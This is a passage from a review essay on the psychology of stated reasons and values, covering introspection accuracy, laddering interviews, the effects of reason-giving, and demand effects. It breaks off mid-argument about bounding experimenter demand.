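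Cash and Oppenheimer concluded that parents may not know their own priorities well enough for school choice policies to work as intended. That seems rather pessimistic, given that the reports pointed to the same school about four times out of five, when there were three schools to choose from. But some errors went in a consistent direction. When each school also had an overall grade from an invented rating service, people gave the grade an average weight of 12 to 17 percent, depending on the version of the study, but reported only 6 to 12 percent. Perhaps they didn't like to think they relied on somebody else's grade.

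The least encouraging result comes from a student thesis in which Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, then rank the attributes. Only 12.9 percent ranked first the attribute that their choices suggested mattered most to them, barely more than the 11 percent or so expected from random guessing. People may know less about their reasons for choosing foods than about their reasons for other choices. But in simulations, Morris and colleagues needed about 100 choices to estimate accurately how much one person weighed each of nine attributes, so the mismatches may often have come from errors in Farber's estimates, which used only 27 choices per person.

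### Going back to the moment of choice

In the studies so far, people reported their reasons without much help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) investigated whether a trained interviewer could help people report their reasons more accurately. They repeated the swapped-photograph experiment with thirty students. After two of the three swaps, the student looked at the photograph and explained the choice as usual. After the other swap, the student had a long interview before explaining the choice.

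For this interview, the experimenter returned the photograph face down. He asked the student to go back to the moment when the two faces appeared, and to see them and hear the question again. Then he asked what the student had looked at first, how they had looked at it, and what had happened next. Whenever the student began to generalize, he brought the conversation back to that choice. He never asked why, because the researchers believe that "why" leads people to explain what they did instead of describing it. The interviews lasted 17 to 45 minutes, after which the student turned over the photograph.

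Students detected 80 percent of the swaps (20 of 25) with the interview and 33 percent (16 of 48) without it. Elsewhere in the paper, the totals are 24 and 46 swaps, which makes little difference. Students also gave much more detail in the interviews. One compared two faces by imagining one laid over the other like tracing paper, and others pictured themselves saying hello to each woman.

The 80 percent includes both immediate and later detections. Students noticed only 8 of the 25 swaps with an interview as soon as they saw the photograph, compared with 5 of the 48 without one. Some of the later detections came after the experimenter had explained the trick and asked which photographs he had swapped. These students may have guessed in some cases, because after a half-hour interview they could single out a photograph as the one that had led to "a lot of questions". The difference in immediate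 detection, 32 percent against 10, is better evidence that the interview helped.

The interview may also have cued people to detect the swap. The interviewer knew which photographs had been swapped, and repeatedly asked the student to picture the original faces. Petitmengin and colleagues reply that he never suggested what the faces looked like, which anyone can check in the transcripts, and that the interview was meant to encourage people to remember. This addresses the worry that he gave away the answer, but his manner could still have made students suspicious. The long interviews always concerned swapped photographs. If some had concerned unswapped ones, the researchers could have seen how often the interview led people to report a swap that hadn't happened.

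Even without any cueing, a student who detects a swap shows that she remembers the face, but she could remember both faces perfectly and still be wrong about what attracted her to one of them. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that if the memory is reliable, the description of the choice probably is too. That is plausible for a claim such as "I looked at her eyes first", which they suggest checking by recording eye movements.

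The interview may also work less well for choices based on feeling. The students who missed the swap after an interview had all chosen by the feeling each face gave them, while most of those who detected it had compared features. Only four or five students missed the swap after an interview, so this may be chance. If it isn't, the interview may also help less with values, since people may feel strongly about honesty without ever having compared it with anything feature by feature.

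The interview was almost the opposite of laddering, because it kept people focused on one choice and asked only how they had made it.

### Testing a stated reason

Someone testing a person's stated reason in ordinary life usually won't have 100 choices to analyse, but can still check whether the reason predicts what the person does next, whether the person gives it again later, and whether the choice changes when the fact the person cited is no longer true. Each check is useful, but it can wrongly count against a real reason or support a false one.

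People's own reports can predict their choices almost as well as their past choices do. Cash and Oppenheimer had 239 people repeat the home-buying test a day or two later with new homes. The percentages people had reported the first time predicted 82 percent of their new choices, and the weights estimated from their earlier choices predicted 84 percent.

A person's real reason for a choice may not predict their later choices well if circumstances change. Ruth may have taken a quiet flat because she was studying for an exam, and care much less about noise a year later. People can also give a false reason that predicts their choices well because it tends to go along with the true one. If Ruth says she likes large flats but high ceilings are what really attract her, her explanation will keep predicting her choices as long as large flats in her city usually have high ceilings. Experimenters separate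 the two reasons by varying size and ceiling height independently, so that some large flats have low ceilings.

Asking people again later seems simpler. In the same study, people's reported weights had an average correlation of 0.76 between the two occasions, compared with 0.47 for the weights estimated from their choices. The second figure is low partly because people chose inconsistently. Even if their preferences had stayed the same, it would have been only about 0.75. People's reports may have been steadier than their choices because they had a settled view of themselves which they applied unevenly, or because they remembered their answers from the day before. A confabulated reason can also recur for as long as the person holds the common belief behind it. A passer-by who thinks people buy stockings for their quality will probably give that reason again next week. Failing to repeat a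 reason is equally hard to interpret, since a person with several real reasons may mention a different one each time.

Checking whether someone would choose differently without the fact they cited comes closest to testing what moved them. If flat A were only as large as flat B, with a size score of 0.4, its value to Ruth would fall from 0.83 to 0.43, and she would switch to flat B. This supports her claim that she chose flat A for its size.

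But suppose the alternative had been a worse flat, C, which scores 0.3 for size, 0.1 for quietness and 0.4 for the kitchen, and is worth only 0.31 to Ruth. Flat A beats it by 0.52, and size accounts for 0.48 of that, so size is clearly her main reason for choosing flat A. If flat A were as small as flat C, it would still be worth 0.35 and Ruth would still choose it, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that size hadn't mattered.

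The test also fails if the person doesn't believe that the fact no longer holds, just as many students never believed that Julie and Mark had done no harm. And a false reason can pass the test if removing one fact changes another. Ruth might say she wants a flat for its garden, and lose interest when the landlord says the garden belongs to a neighbour. Perhaps she cared about the garden, or perhaps she now distrusts the landlord. If an interviewer instead asks her to imagine the flat without a garden, she may turn it down only because she has just called the garden important, so her answer would need checking too.

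### From apartments to values

This accuracy may carry over to more personal subjects. Cash and Oppenheimer found similar correlations when people chose homes and when they chose romantic partners by attributes such as education and political affiliation. If people were generally unaware of their reasons when a choice involved their values, the correlations for partners should have been weaker. But the partners were imaginary, and nobody had to admit an unflattering preference to someone they knew. Morris and colleagues suggest that in social choices, people may be motivated to overlook or hide their biases.

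Choosing between descriptions can also differ from choosing between the things themselves. In another of Cash and Oppenheimer's studies, people chose one of three songs based on listed facts such as tempo, length and decade, then listened to all three. Only 40 percent most enjoyed the song they had chosen, compared with about a third expected by chance. A person could know exactly how she weighs such facts and still not know what she likes in a song.

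Laddering is also harder than the tasks in these experiments. Participants only had to say how much each attribute on a list had mattered, whereas laddering respondents have to come up with the reasons themselves. Morris and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words how they had chosen, which is closer to laddering, but didn't analyse those answers in the paper.

More importantly, the experiments tested only the bottom of the ladder. They show that people can often tell which features of a home or film influenced them, but not whether people know why those features matter to them. The traveller in the airline study might be right that he chose his flight for the extra space but wrong that he wanted the space for his self-esteem.

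A researcher could use the method with Anna by asking her to choose between telling the truth and lying in many invented situations, then estimating how much weight she gives to the effect on the friendship. But even an accurate estimate wouldn't show whether she values her friendships for themselves or only because they keep her from being alone.

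## Whether giving reasons changes the value

Asking Anna to explain why she values honesty could change how much she values it, or lead her to value it for a reason she has only just thought of. Even a perfect estimate of the weight she gave honesty before the interview would describe her only as she was then. Likewise, the answer she gives in the interview could be accurate at the time but wrong about her both before the interview and a month later.

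### Is there anything in there?

In a 1991 article on how researchers elicit values, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked whether there is "anything in there" to elicit. Some researchers assume that people hold articulated values, meaning that they already know what they want on most subjects and a well-worded question brings out the answer. Others assume that people hold only a few basic values, along with settled views on matters they have often had to decide, and have to derive an answer on the spot when asked about anything else.

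Suppose a survey asks Anna how much extra tax she would pay to stop a developer draining a marsh. If she has an articulated value, she has at least a rough figure in mind before she reads the question. If she has only basic values, she cares about birds, about people who need houses and about her own budget, but has never weighed these against each other. She may then name a higher figure if the survey mentions the birds before the houses than if it mentions the houses first. Either figure would draw on concerns she already had, and neither would misreport her values, because she had no figure in mind before the survey.

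If people have to construct their answers like this, an interviewer can't avoid influencing the answers, because her questions affect which considerations people have in mind. Fischhoff (1997), in *Eliciting Environmental Values A Constructivist Approach*, reports on a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency that started from this view. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that surveys asking for direct, unemotional answers are poorly suited to ethical values, and proposes more indirect questions, some built around stories.

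The best-known evidence that people construct preferences comes from gambling. Many people would rather have a good chance of winning a little money than a small chance of winning a lot, yet they put a higher price on the second bet. Choosing and pricing should rank the bets in the same order. Because they don't, Slovic (1995) asks in *The construction of preference* in what sense preferences exist at all. That doubt goes a little far, because nearly everyone would prefer either bet to losing the same amount of money. People may have firm preferences between some things and have to construct the rest.

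Something similar may be true of values. *The Use of Social Values*, a thesis by Frost (2006), describes a proposal by the psychologists Clive Seligman and Albert Katz that people construct their value systems to fit the issue in front of them. For example, people's ratings of the sanctity of life depended on whether the issue was abortion or capital punishment. But when Shalom Schwartz and his colleagues had people in more than 60 countries rate 56 ideals, such as honesty and success, they found much the same pattern of correlations between the ratings in most countries. Random answers wouldn't have produced that pattern, though people could have constructed their answers in similar ways.

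### Thinking too much about jam

Timothy Wilson, who wrote the 1977 paper on introspection with Nisbett, later studied what happens to a preference when people explain it. He and his colleagues illustrate this with a woman looking at a Monet. She likes it but would struggle to say why. If someone asks for her reasons, she finds it easiest to say that some of the colours aren't very pleasing and that a haystack is a dull subject. She infers from this that she doesn't much like the painting, and for a while she doesn't. Once she stops thinking about reasons, her original liking returns.

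On this account, a person may sincerely report a new attitude based on reasons that had little to do with the old one. Wilson and his colleagues don't think this always happens. People often find reasons that support what they already feel, and some attitudes are easy to explain. For example, there are few plausible reasons for liking a can opener, and they are probably the right ones.

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The ratings of the students who wrote about their majors had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.11 for those who explained their views of the jams.

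In a second study, 243 students chose courses for the following semester. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with the evaluations of students who had taken the courses. So did those who had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Wilson and Schooler thought that giving reasons had drawn attention to the wrong features, whereas evaluating everything had made the courses seem more alike.

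The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, raises several objections to the jam study. The students' reasons agreed closely with their ratings, but this may have been a demand effect, in which students tried to be consistent because they expected the researchers to check. Most of the students also tasted all five jams before explaining any, so they may have confused them. In an early version of the study, five people gave their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, but five people are too few to settle the matter.

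Students can also prefer a jam that experts dislike without being mistaken. Wilson and his colleagues accepted this and designed their next study so that people could judge their own choices.

### The posters

In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), 43 women at the University of Virginia looked at five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous. Half of the women wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All of them then rated the posters from 1 to 9 and could take one home.

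| Poster | Liking, no reasons given | Liking, reasons given | Took it home, no reasons given | Took it home, reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat on a rope | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat at a fence | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

The women who explained their views found it easier to praise the humorous posters than to criticise them. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for each painting. But almost none of the women who didn't explain their views wanted a humorous poster, so these reasons probably don't show what such women normally look for in a poster.

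About three and a half weeks later, a researcher phoned the women to ask whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. On a standardised scale, the answers averaged −0.26 for the women who had given reasons and 0.26 for the others. Wilson's account predicts this difference if people's usual tastes return. Lower initial liking doesn't seem to explain it, since the women who had given reasons rated their chosen poster at least as highly as the others did before taking it home.

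Demand effects are a less likely explanation here than in the jam study. The researchers told the women they would not have to hand in their reasons, and the experimenter put the sheets in a bin in front of them, though a coder read the sheets later. The women also chose their posters alone, from rolls with only the blank side showing.

The account fits less well for the women who gave reasons but still chose a painting. They should have had little to regret, yet they were less satisfied than the women who chose a painting without giving reasons (−0.10 against 0.23). This difference may mean nothing, because the comparison includes only 33 women, grouped partly by the poster they chose. But the study can't show that changing their minds made people unhappy.

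Giving reasons seemed to have less effect on people who knew more about the subject. Women who had taken few art courses gave the paintings an average rating of 7.39 without giving reasons and 5.56 when they gave them. For women who had taken more courses, the averages were 6.25 and 6.50. The evidence that the effect differed between these groups was weak (p = 0.10), but it agreed with a 1989 study of politics by Wilson, Dolores Kraft and Dana Dunn. In that study, giving reasons changed the political attitudes only of people who knew little about politics. These people gave a mixture of reasons for and against, which made it easier for the reasons to point away from their original view.

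Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the jam or poster study, which is a weakness because both were small. Researchers have tested the related claim that people choose better after a distraction than after deliberating. *On making the right choice* reports no such advantage among 399 people, and finds that earlier support for it came from small, underpowered studies. Wilson studied something different, the effect of writing down one's reasons, but his evidence also comes from small, underpowered studies.

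### Values that nobody argues about

Gregory Maio and James Olson suspected that a value, such as Anna's commitment to honesty, is no harder to shift than an attitude, such as her view of the poster of a cat on a rope, though one would expect it to be. *Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) proposed that values are beliefs that people widely share and rarely question. Social psychologists already used "truism" for beliefs that hardly anyone has practised defending, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth.

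According to Frost, a belief has to meet two conditions to count as a truism in this sense. People must agree with it strongly, and they must lack cognitive support for it, meaning arguments and information in its favour. He explains how values could meet these conditions by describing how children learn them. Adults tell a child that everyone should be fully honest, and since few people disagree, the child has little occasion to work out why. In Maio and Olson's view, a value is important to people because they feel strongly about it and remember acting on it.

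They tested this in three experiments:

1. People analysed their reasons for particular values, and their ratings of those values changed. Maio and Olson argued that this would happen only if people lacked support for them. Someone with a stock of good arguments would recall those and stay where she was.
2. The researchers supplied some people with supporting arguments before asking for their reasons. The ratings of these people did not change in the same way. Only people without supplied arguments changed their ratings because of the analysis.
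3. The effect appeared across a range of personality differences. The researchers also checked how well people's value ratings predicted their attitudes on related issues. For high self-monitors, who adapt what they say and do to the company they are in, ratings made after analysing reasons predicted those attitudes less well than ratings made before. For others, there was no such loss.

These results matter for laddering because an interviewer who asks for reasons before recording how important a value is may get a different rating than if she had asked for the rating first. For high self-monitors, the later rating also seems to have been a poorer guide to their other views. Perhaps they gave reasons they thought would sound good and then rated the value to match. If so, ratings taken after an interview are least reliable for the people most likely to adapt their answers to the interviewer.

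The second experiment is the best evidence that missing arguments cause the change, because the researchers controlled who received arguments. It isn't conclusive, though. Supplying arguments for a value also suggests that the researchers approve of it, which could discourage people from lowering their ratings. People who have just read a list of reasons can also repeat it without examining their own.

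A lack of arguments does not show that a value is shallow, because the value may be foundational. If Anna values honesty for its own sake but the benefits she can think of seem small, she may conclude that honesty matters less to her than she had thought. She would then rate it lower because she had judged a foundational value by its usefulness.

Frost cites other research by Maio and Olson, with Mark Bernard, which found evidence that both personal values and the values people hold for society are truisms. This suggests that the effect is not confined to one kind of value. But people may be much better prepared to defend some values than others. A campaigner for equality has heard and answered the objections many times, so she should have the supporting reasons that Maio and Olson found most people lacked.

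### When reasons strengthen a value

If people have few arguments for a value, thinking of some should also make the value easier to defend. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) had some people prepare a defence of equality before reading a message that attacked it, either by coming up with arguments for equality or by responding to arguments against it. Both groups were less persuaded by the attack than people who had prepared no defence. A laddering interview could work the same way. Anna might leave with a better answer for a colleague who says honesty is for fools, even if her rating of honesty has not gone up.

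Reasons may also affect what people do. A 1973 experiment that Frost describes shows how little a value can influence conduct. Theology students on their way to give a talk passed someone who appeared ill. Of those who were on time, 63 percent stopped to help, compared with 10 percent of those who were late. It made no difference whether the talk was about the Good Samaritan.

In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) tested whether people act on their values more when they have reasons for them. In one experiment, some people listed their reasons for valuing equality and rated its importance, while others only rated it. Both groups then divided points between their own team and another team, in what they believed was a separate study. Despite substantial incentives to favour their own team, people who had listed reasons divided the points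 more equally than those who had not. In a second experiment, people who had thought about their reasons for being helpful behaved more helpfully than people who had rated their positive feelings about helpfulness.

The researchers suggested that the listed reasons worked by bringing concrete cases to mind. They did not work by making equality seem more important. People who mentioned cases such as affirmative action at work shared more equally than people who listed only general reasons. This comparison was not randomised, and people who think of such cases may already care more about equality.

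In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (2009), Maio, Hahn and colleagues had some people consider discrimination against women at work and others consider discrimination against left-handed people. Both are unfair, but only the first is a typical example of inequality. When people later divided points between two teams that had nothing to do with sex or handedness, those who had considered the typical example shared more equally. In three of the four experiments, reading about the typical example was enough to have this effect, and people didn't have to give any reasons.

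So in the earlier study, the examples rather than the reasons may have changed how people behaved. If so, laddering is a poor way to encourage people to act on their values, because each "why" usually leads away from particular cases. An interviewer who wanted Anna to be more honest would do better to ask her about a day when a friend needed the truth.

### Defending an answer one never gave

In the experiments on swapped questionnaire answers, many people argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) investigated whether those arguments had any effect afterwards. In the first of two experiments, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly changed some of their answers. One group only had to confirm the answers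 they were shown, while the other also had to explain them. Everyone rated the issues again later in the session and a week after it.

People's opinions moved towards the altered answers, and the shift was still present a week later. It was larger among those who had given arguments. Strandberg also concludes in his thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, that confabulated reasoning was important in changing people's attitudes. Both groups had seen the false answers, which makes the comparison between them useful. But explaining an answer also means spending longer with it, so extra exposure could account for some of the difference.

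Another explanation is faulty memory. In the experiment reported in *Self-delivered misinformation*, researchers later asked people to recall their original answers. When people had accepted an altered answer, they misremembered the original in the direction of the alteration 68 percent of the time. They misremembered only 19 percent of unaltered answers. Someone who misremembers her earlier answer may repeat the misremembered answer to be consistent, without having been persuaded by any argument. When Rieznik and colleagues altered people's answers in Argentina, they found no change in voting intentions, whereas researchers in Sweden did.

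People can shift their opinions even when nobody tricks them about what they said. In a study described in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, people wrote an essay about a proposal and became more favourable to it by about 0.55 standard deviations. A week later, the shift from their original view was still 0.50.

The arguments in these studies could change people's views because they supported a position different from the one people started with. A laddering respondent normally defends her own answer. Her value is more likely to change if she has accepted an interviewer's inaccurate summary of it. Anna may also become more afraid of letting people down in the week after she spends five minutes explaining that fear.

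### Four thousand British voters

Asking people to defend their actual opinions had much less effect in an experiment reported in *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (Blumenau, 2025). Blumenau surveyed 3,010 people in the UK in January 2022, and 2,545 of them again in May and June, along with 1,438 new respondents. Each person answered questions on four of six issues, including income tax, the minimum wage and transgender rights. Before answering, half of them had to think very carefully about their view and give as many reasons for it as possible.

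Blumenau wanted to test a theory by the political scientist John Zaller. It holds that voters have a store of partly conflicting considerations about an issue, and form an opinion by averaging the few that come to mind. If a voter draws J considerations, v<sub>1</sub> to v<sub>J</sub>, the opinion she reports is:

V = (v<sub>1</sub> + v<sub>2</sub> + ... + v<sub>J</sub>) / J

If a voter's reported opinion is the average of J considerations, each drawn independently from a store with variance σ², the variance of that opinion is σ²/J. Drawing four considerations instead of one would cut the variance to a quarter, so her answers should change less from one survey to the next. Suppose, as an invented example, that the variance between voters' average opinions is also σ². The correlation between their answers in two surveys would then be 0.5 with one consideration per answer and 0.8 with four.

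Giving reasons made little difference to how consistent people's answers were between the two waves. The correlation between waves was only 0.007 higher among people who gave reasons, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.049. Giving reasons also did little to bring voters closer together or drive them apart. Blumenau measured polarisation by how far answers lay from the average, and the difference between the groups was 0.000 in the first wave and 0.016 in the second. People who gave reasons did not end up further to the left or right on average.

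In one apparent exception, giving reasons in the first wave raised the average correlation between people's views on different issues by 0.086, suggesting that their politics had become more consistent. The increase was 0.100 when the same people gave reasons again, but only 0.005 among the new respondents. The first result may well have been due to chance, since there was also no such increase for pairs of issues that Blumenau had expected to share reasons, such as the minimum wage and zero-hours contracts.

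People took the task seriously. They typically spent 69 seconds on an issue before giving their opinion, compared with 6 seconds in the other group, and wrote 15 to 22 words. That is enough for a reason or two, but probably not for a thorough search of their beliefs. Blumenau also points out that voters' reasons could cause their opinions without the task changing those opinions, if voters draw on the same considerations every time.

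His measures describe groups, so some people could have moved left while others moved right. But large, haphazard movements would have made answers less stable or more spread out, and on average neither happened. Changes he didn't measure are harder to rule out. Having a reason ready may have made people more confident, but he had no data on how strongly they held their opinions.

### What could reconcile the results

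Blumenau's respondents gave their opinions directly after their reasons, as the students did with the jams and posters. Any temporary change should therefore have shown up, so timing does not explain the result.

The topic may explain more. People struggle to say what makes a painting beautiful, so the reasons that come to mind may have little to do with why they like it. They have heard arguments about income tax for years, and the arguments they remember probably support the side they are already on. People hear values such as honesty praised all the time but seldom hear them defended, which may be why Maio and Olson found that ratings of values changed. Blumenau suggests that people may also react to politics so strongly that any reasons they think of will support their first reaction.

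How much people have already thought about the topic should matter for the same reason. In a later project summary on the grants database Grantome, the poster study's researchers proposed that whether people retrieve an attitude or construct one depends on how strong the original attitude is, what other information is available, and whether they are able and motivated to think about it. But Blumenau's results don't fit this well. Giving reasons had no more effect on people who paid little attention to politics than on those who paid a lot, whereas the 1989 study found a change only among the less knowledgeable. Attention isn't the same as knowledge, but Blumenau's sample was so much larger than those in most of Wilson's studies that his result deserves more weight on political topics.

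The studies also measured different things. A person can rate equality the same as before and still share points more fairly, or resist an attack that would once have persuaded her. Blumenau would have found no effect on that person's stated opinion. Her rating can also change without any change in what she does. To find out whether a ladder had changed how much Anna values honesty, a researcher would need to look at both her ratings and her conduct, then check both again some weeks later.

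Asking more than once doesn't necessarily increase the effect. Wilson and Kraft had people analyse their reasons four times, and their attitudes changed about as much as they did after one analysis. This suggests that repeating a question soon stops producing new reasons. In a ladder, though, each question is about something different. By the fourth "why", Anna is explaining why lasting friendships matter, and she may have even fewer arguments ready for that than for honesty.

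## What a repeated why tells the respondent

By the fourth "why", Anna may be short of arguments, but she also knows that the interviewer has heard three answers and is still asking. She may conclude that he wants more than she has given him, and guess what kind of answer would satisfy him. If that guess changes what she says next, her answer is partly a demand effect.

### Working out what the questioner wants

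Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, used the term "demand characteristics" for all the cues a participant can use to work out what the experimenter hopes to find. They include rumours about the study, the setting and the experimenter's manner. Orne opened with a 1908 complaint that participants cheerfully report whatever the investigator is most eager to find, and that the investigator's questions "suggest the shade of reply expected".

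Orne asked some acquaintances for a favour and then told them to do five push-ups. They typically replied "Why?" Others, who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment, were told to do the same and typically replied "Where?" He also had people do page after page of sums and tear up each page after finishing it. They kept going for hours, and many thought it was a test of endurance. People in a study tend to assume the researcher has a good reason for a strange request. A respondent who finds the fifth "why" strange will probably assume the same and try to be useful.

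In lectures at Harvard in 1967, the philosopher Paul Grice described rules of conversation that explain such inferences. He proposed that people expect each other to say as much as the conversation needs and no more, to say what they believe, to be relevant and to be clear. When a remark seems to break one of these rules, the listener looks for a purpose that would make sense of it. If a friend asks you the time and asks again as soon as you answer, you assume he misheard you or doubts your watch.

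Anna says that her friends can rely on her. Everyone knows why that is a good thing, so when the interviewer asks why it is important to her, she may infer that he wants a less obvious answer. She then skips "because they're my friends", which could be the whole truth, and looks for something more personal. Laddering may therefore miss reasons that respondents think are too obvious to mention.

### Repeating a question and climbing a ladder

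Experiments with children show that repeating a question can change the answer. In a task devised by Jean Piaget, an adult shows a child two equal rows of counters and asks whether they have the same number. The adult then spreads out one row and asks again, and many young children now say the longer row has more. In 1974 the psychologists Susan Rose and Marion Blank left out the first question for some six-year-olds, and those children made fewer mistakes. A child who hears the same question twice may think the adult wants a different answer.

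The effect of repeating a question also depends on its form. In 1991 Debra Poole and Lawrence White repeatedly questioned children and adults about an incident they had witnessed. Repeating open questions made little difference, but four-year-olds were prone to change their answers to repeated yes-or-no questions.

Adults answering surveys may be less likely to change their answers when a question is repeated. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston concluded in 2021 that researchers can safely ask the same question before and after showing people new material. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* objects that this conclusion depends on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of fairly practised respondents. The new material also gives people an innocent explanation for being asked again, which Piaget's children may not have had.

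Each question in a ladder after the first is about the previous answer, so a ladder doesn't repeat a question in this sense. If the interviewer asked Anna twice why honesty is important to her, her second answer could replace her first. In a ladder, the interviewer instead asks why it matters that her friends can rely on her, taking for granted that it does. She has no reason to infer that her first answer was wrong, only that the interviewer doesn't think it complete.

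But the wording can make a new question sound like a repeated one. In "Why is that important to you?", "that" could mean honesty itself or that Anna's friends can rely on her. If Anna thinks the interviewer is still asking about honesty, she may offer a better reason for it, for example that lying is exhausting. The analyst would then record that she wants her friends to rely on her because lying is exhausting. The interviewer can prevent this by asking "Why is it important to you that they can rely on you?"

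Some laddering techniques do in effect repeat a question. An interviewer may stay silent after a respondent says "no particular reason", which leaves the original question open, or may return to a stalled ladder later in the hour and ask the question again. The experiments on repetition are more directly relevant to these techniques than to an ordinary step up the ladder.

### When "why" sounds like criticism

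Conversation analysts, who closely study recordings of talk, have found another reason why respondents might feel that an answer was inadequate. Bolden and Robinson (2011), in *Soliciting accounts with why-interrogatives in conversation*, argue that someone who asks a question such as "Why did you do that?" lacks an explanation that the other person may be able to give, but knows enough about the act to suggest that it goes against common sense. So people often use such questions when they are complaining, criticising or blaming.

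A laddering interviewer, by contrast, asks why about everything, including things nobody would criticise, and he can explain this at the start. He also asks more about what matters to people than about what they did. Anna is unlikely to hear an accusation when he asks why she wants her friends to rely on her. But a man who has just said he likes his neighbours to envy his car might well hear one, and look for a more respectable reason. If so, the word "why" distorts answers most when the true answer is unflattering.

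Whether a why-question gets a reason also depends on how it fits into the conversation. *The use of why questions in child and adolescent mental health assessments* reports that children usually gave a reason if the question came at a suitable point, was tied to what they had just said, and concerned something within their own knowledge. They rarely did if any of these was missing. Laddering questions are always tied to the last answer, and the words "to you" keep them to things the respondent might know. Towards the top of a ladder, it becomes more doubtful that the respondent knows the answer. Anna, for example, may know why she is honest with friends but not why she minds being alone.

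### Answers that nobody questions

In *Situated actions and vocabularies of motive* (1940), the sociologist C. Wright Mills treated motives as words that people use, about themselves and others, when someone questions what they have done. He rejected the idea that a stated motive is the outward sign of something inside the person. Each kind of situation has its own accepted "vocabulary" of motives, and a motive is adequate if it satisfies the questioner. A company director might tell her shareholders that a donation was good publicity and tell the charity that it was a duty.

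Much of the later research concerns people at risk of stigma. *The Continuing Significance of Vocabularies of Motive for Symbolic Interactionist Thought* (2024) reviews work on how people use accounts of their motives to reduce that risk.

Mills's idea suggests that ladders may also end at self-esteem, belonging and family life because few people would think of challenging those answers. A respondent who gives one of them may have reached a foundational reason, or only an answer that a polite listener accepts. Changing the listener would help to show which. Someone who ends at self-esteem with a market researcher and at service to others with a priest is probably choosing from two vocabularies, though people can also have both reasons and mention the one that suits the listener.

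The reasons people state can also be the reasons they act on. People choosing between homes gave reports that matched their choices well, which they could hardly have done by reciting whatever sounded acceptable. Mills himself thought that acceptable reasons could influence conduct, because a person who can't think how she would explain a plan to others may give it up.

### Who is listening

Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation that one may have to justify views or decisions to somebody. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested how it affects thinking. They asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and affirmative action. Some expected their answers to remain anonymous. The rest expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant,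 whose views were unknown, consistently liberal or consistently conservative. Half of the people wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and half afterwards.

Coders scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called the death penalty barbaric got 1, and someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person got 3. The opinion scale also ran from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more liberal views.

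| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People's thinking was most complex when they didn't know the listener's views and hadn't yet taken a position. If they knew the listener's views and wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, their opinions moved towards the listener's. Once they had committed to an opinion, expecting to defend it made their thinking simpler, and they mostly listed reasons why they were right.

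Some of the conformity was genuine. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal listener listed fewer conservative thoughts than those expecting no listener (an average of 0.49, compared with 0.78), although the researchers had promised to keep the lists confidential. When Tetlock and colleagues adjusted for the thoughts people had listed, the shift in opinion shrank but did not disappear. So a listener's views can affect which considerations a person thinks of, as well as what she is willing to say. In such cases, the answer is both constructed and shaped by demand.

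In their review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that self-critical thinking is most likely when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed listener whose views they don't know. It also helps if the listener wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason for asking, and cares more about how people reached their view than what it is. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock similarly recommended a respected audience whose views are unknown, without pressure to justify the past. He compared some shifts towards an audience's views to an elastic band, which suggests that people return to their old view when the audience has gone.

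A good laddering interviewer meets several of these conditions, since he hides his own views and has an obvious reason to ask. But laddering asks questions in the wrong order, because the respondent states her preference before explaining it, like the people who gave their opinions first. An interviewer could instead have Anna list reasons for and against frankness before asking how much it matters to her. Her reasons would probably be more balanced, but they might not be truer, because someone who thinks harder can also come up with considerations that had never influenced her.

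### Telling people what the researcher hopes for

Researchers usually try to hide their aims. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, did the opposite. They told some participants that they expected people to do more of something than usual, and others that they expected less. Suppose a is the average response people would give if they had no wish to please the researcher, a<sup>+</sup> the average among those told to expect more, and a<sup>−</sup> the average among those told to expect less. If the ordinary cues in a study have less influence than these open statements, then:

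a<sup>−</sup> ≤ a ≤ a<sup>+</sup>

The same reasoning gives limits for the difference between two conditions, 1 and 0:

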